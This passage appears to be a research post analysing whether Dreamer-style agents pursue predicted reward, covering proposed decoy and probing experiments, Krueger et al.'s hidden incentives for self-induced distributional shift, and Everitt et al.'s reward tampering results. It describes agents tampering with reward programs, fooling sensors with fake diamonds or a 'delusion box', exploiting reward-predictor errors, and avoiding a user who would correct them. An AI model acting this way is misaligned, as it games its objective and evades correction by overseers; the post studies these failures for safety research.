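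These results suggest that an agent's behavior follows its reward predictor even when the predictor is out of date, whether the agent uses a planner or an actor. But DreamerV2 kept training its actor after the reward changed, so the experiments show what training selects for but not what a frozen actor pursues.

A frozen network can still adapt to changed rewards if it receives them as input. A commenter in the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* gives the example of a network trained to choose the left of two arms. If the reward moves to the right arm after training stops, a simple network keeps choosing left. A recurrent network that receives its past rewards may switch after about five failures, because it learned a procedure for finding the reward during training. The first Dreamer's encoder receives images and actions but no rewards, so its actor could adapt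 this way only if the image revealed the reward, as a game's score display does, and it would then be following the real reward rather than the predicted one.

### Decoys for the reward predictor

A better test would put the agent in a situation where the prediction and the real outcome differ. In the robot example, an experimenter could offer a blue cup and a red book. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts if the actor never encountered this situation in training.

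| Change to the room | Learned responses | Outcome-seeking | Score-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chair blocks the usual path to the red cup | Probably fails | Finds another path | Finds another path |
| A blue cup and a red book are within reach | Depends on the rules | Shelves the cup | Shelves the book |
| A chair blocks the path to both objects | Probably fails | Finds a path to the cup | Finds a path to the book |

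Only the last row separates all three. The book alone is not enough, because an actor with the rule "grasp red things" would also choose it.

The encoder could make the test misleading, because the actor receives only latent states. If the encoder represents the book as a cup, even an outcome-seeking actor will shelve the book by mistake. The experimenter should check that a separate classifier can distinguish the book from the cup using the latent states alone.

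An actor can also share the predictor's mistakes without representing its scores, because both learn from the same latent states. In Dreamer 4, both take the same output of the shared transformer as input. As a control, one could train a second reward predictor on the same data from different initial weights, then use it to train a second actor. The decoys would be objects that the first predictor overrates and the second does not. If only the first actor took detours to reach them, it would have learned those errors from its own predictor.

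Cases of exploitation in ordinary training don't meet these conditions. Kieto's policy for the ten-hero game stopped fighting when the model predicted too much reward for safely gathering experience. The policy may have been pursuing predicted reward, or it may have learned a habit of keeping away from enemies. One way to tell these apart would be to make the usual safe places yield no experience and see whether the policy moved elsewhere to find it.

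### Looking for reward inside the actor

Researchers can also look for a goal in the actor's activations, the numbers that its layers compute. They usually train a probe, a simple model that recovers some quantity, such as the predicted reward or the critic's value, from these activations.

Finding reward information in the actor's input would be weak evidence that the actor uses it. Hafner and colleagues trained the first Dreamer's latent states partly to predict reward, so a probe could find that information even if the actor ignored it. The problem is greater in Dreamer 4, because before imagination training they train the output that feeds the actor to predict the current reward and the rewards of the next eight steps. Probing the actor's later layers is more informative, but an untrained actor also passes on much of its input and should serve as a comparison.

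The experimenter would then have to change the activations and observe the effect on the actions. Suppose a layer contains the cup's height x and the predicted reward r, and the actor outputs 2x. A probe could recover r perfectly, but changing r would not affect the action.

If changing r does alter the action, the result is still ambiguous. In the training data, the predicted reward is high exactly when a cup is on the shelf, so a probe for one also works for the other. To tell the two apart, the experimenter would need activations from scenes with red books and blue cups. The actor might also use the current reward only as a cue, for example to hold still once the reward is high. Stronger evidence of a goal would be activations that represent the rewards expected from several possible actions and determine which action the actor takes.

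### An incentive to shape the model's data

An actor that explores the real environment also influences its own later training, because its actions determine the data on which the agent next fits its world model. Let φ be the weights of the world model and Ĵ(θ, φ) the imagined return of an actor with parameters θ. The full effect of θ on a later imagined return is

dĴ/dθ = ∂Ĵ/∂θ + (∂Ĵ/∂φ)(dφ/dθ)

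The second term is the gain from actions that cause the next model to predict higher rewards. Dreamer computes only the first term, because it freezes φ while the actor trains.

Suppose action A earns a real reward of 1 and action B earns 0, but recording B would make the next predictor overrate every state by 5. Taking B would raise later imagined returns. But the current model predicts a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, so the actor learns to choose A.

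*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive present if some behavior would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is revealed if the learner would acquire that behavior at above-chance levels given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. Dreamer's incentive to shape its model is present, but the actor's update should keep it hidden.

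Krueger and colleagues tested whether such incentives stay hidden in several simple learners, none of which had a world model. In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, with these rewards:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step but lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The discount factor was 0, so the agent was supposed to consider only the current reward and defect.

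Agents trained with REINFORCE alone almost always defected, as intended. Agents often acted on the incentive to cooperate when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many agents in parallel and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations and frequent replacement made cooperation more likely. Agents cooperated even when the outer loop compared them after every step. One probable reason is that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step earlier, so its current reward tends to be higher.

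Even without an outer loop, Q-learning (which learns a value for each action) kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent could not observe its previous action, so it credited the current action with rewards that the previous one had caused. Dreamer's latent state includes a memory that takes the previous action as input, which should make this error less likely.

The results suggest that if researchers trained many Dreamer agents, each with its own model and data, and kept those with the highest imagined returns, they could favor agents whose actions had inflated their own models' predictions. This could happen even though no actor's gradient rewards such actions. Selecting by realized return avoids the problem because inflated predictions don't raise returns in the real environment. Kieto's loop selected this way, replacing its anchor policy only after more wins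 in real games.

The world model could have a similar incentive to keep the actor in places that are easy to predict, since this would make its predictions more accurate. Krueger and colleagues studied a comparable case with a simulated news recommender that predicts which articles users will click. Adding population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and by more. Recommenders trained this way caused more change than the others only when their accuracy was above 60%. In Dreamer, the ordinary prediction loss treats the recordings as fixed, so this incentive should stay hidden unless researchers also select agents by their models' prediction error.

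Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentives again by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's actions benefited the next learner to arrive. In most versions of the game, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. But with ten learners and replacement after every step, cooperation still reached 20% at times. The method also did not work well for the news recommender.

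### When tampering pays

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) is a theoretical study of when an agent that is very good at maximizing a given objective would have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward. In the paper's sense, an agent has this goal if it can cause the tampering and the tampering increases the reward it observes. The paper analyzes objectives rather than the goals of trained networks, so its results do not show which hypothesis is true of Dreamer's actor.

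Their running example is a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the program that computes the reward mistakenly rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. If the agent passes a user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also change the program itself by stepping on two special tiles. An ordinary agent that maximizes observed reward will change the program to reward both rocks and diamonds, then push both into the goal area.

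Everitt and colleagues trace one solution to a 2007 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber. The agent judges all future states by its present reward function, even if that function is going to change. With Θₜ for the reward function at step t and k for the present step, the objective changes from

R(sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

to

R(sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

Rewriting the program then no longer increases the objective directly. But the agent may still have an incentive to protect the program, because the program will affect its future actions. In the grid, an agent that accounts for this avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its present reward function will also guide its later actions has no reason to avoid the user or use the tiles, so it collects diamonds as intended.

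An agent can also tamper with its observations while leaving the reward function unchanged. Everitt and colleagues cite Ring and Orseau's 2011 "delusion box", which an agent builds around itself and its reward function to control all of the function's inputs. In a milder version of the grid example, the agent sticks pictures of diamonds on its camera lens and collects rewards for them.

As a remedy, Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 to compute the reward from the agent's belief about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that remembers sticking pictures of diamonds on its lens can still represent where the real diamonds are. But the reward function has to interpret these beliefs correctly, or the agent can collect reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. An actor that exploits errors in a Dreamer reward predictor similarly enters latent states for which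 the predicted reward is too high.

### Which of these agents Dreamer resembles

During one round of imagination, Dreamer closely resembles an agent that combines both remedies. It computes rewards from latent states, which summarize its past observations much as a belief does. It uses the same reward predictor and dynamics network at every imagined step, and it assumes the current actor will choose all later actions. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent has no instrumental goal to change its predictive model if the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. This is consistent with the absence of the missing term from Dreamer's gradient.

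The resemblance weakens when Dreamer refits its reward predictor to newly recorded rewards. Suppose a Dreamer agent in the rocks-and-diamonds grid steps on the special tiles by accident while exploring. The recordings then show high rewards for collecting both rocks and diamonds after stepping there. The predictor can learn this pattern, since the latent state can track which tiles the agent has visited. In the next round of imagination, the actor learns to visit the tiles on purpose. The predictor's weights stay frozen throughout that round, but it has already learned to predict high rewards after tampering.

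A better predictor would not help with the fake diamonds or the pictures on the camera lens, because the recorded rewards themselves are wrong. Even if the latent state represents the real diamonds perfectly, the predictor learns to match the recorded rewards, which count the fake ones. Over several rounds, Dreamer therefore resembles the ordinary agent that maximizes observed reward. Hibbard's remedy would require rewards that depend on the real diamonds, such as rewards given by people who could see the whole grid.

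Dreamer 4 avoids this feedback because Hafner and colleagues finalized its set of recordings before its actor began training in imagination. The actor cannot add evidence that tampering leads to reward, although the reward predictor could still learn this from any tampering already in the recordings.
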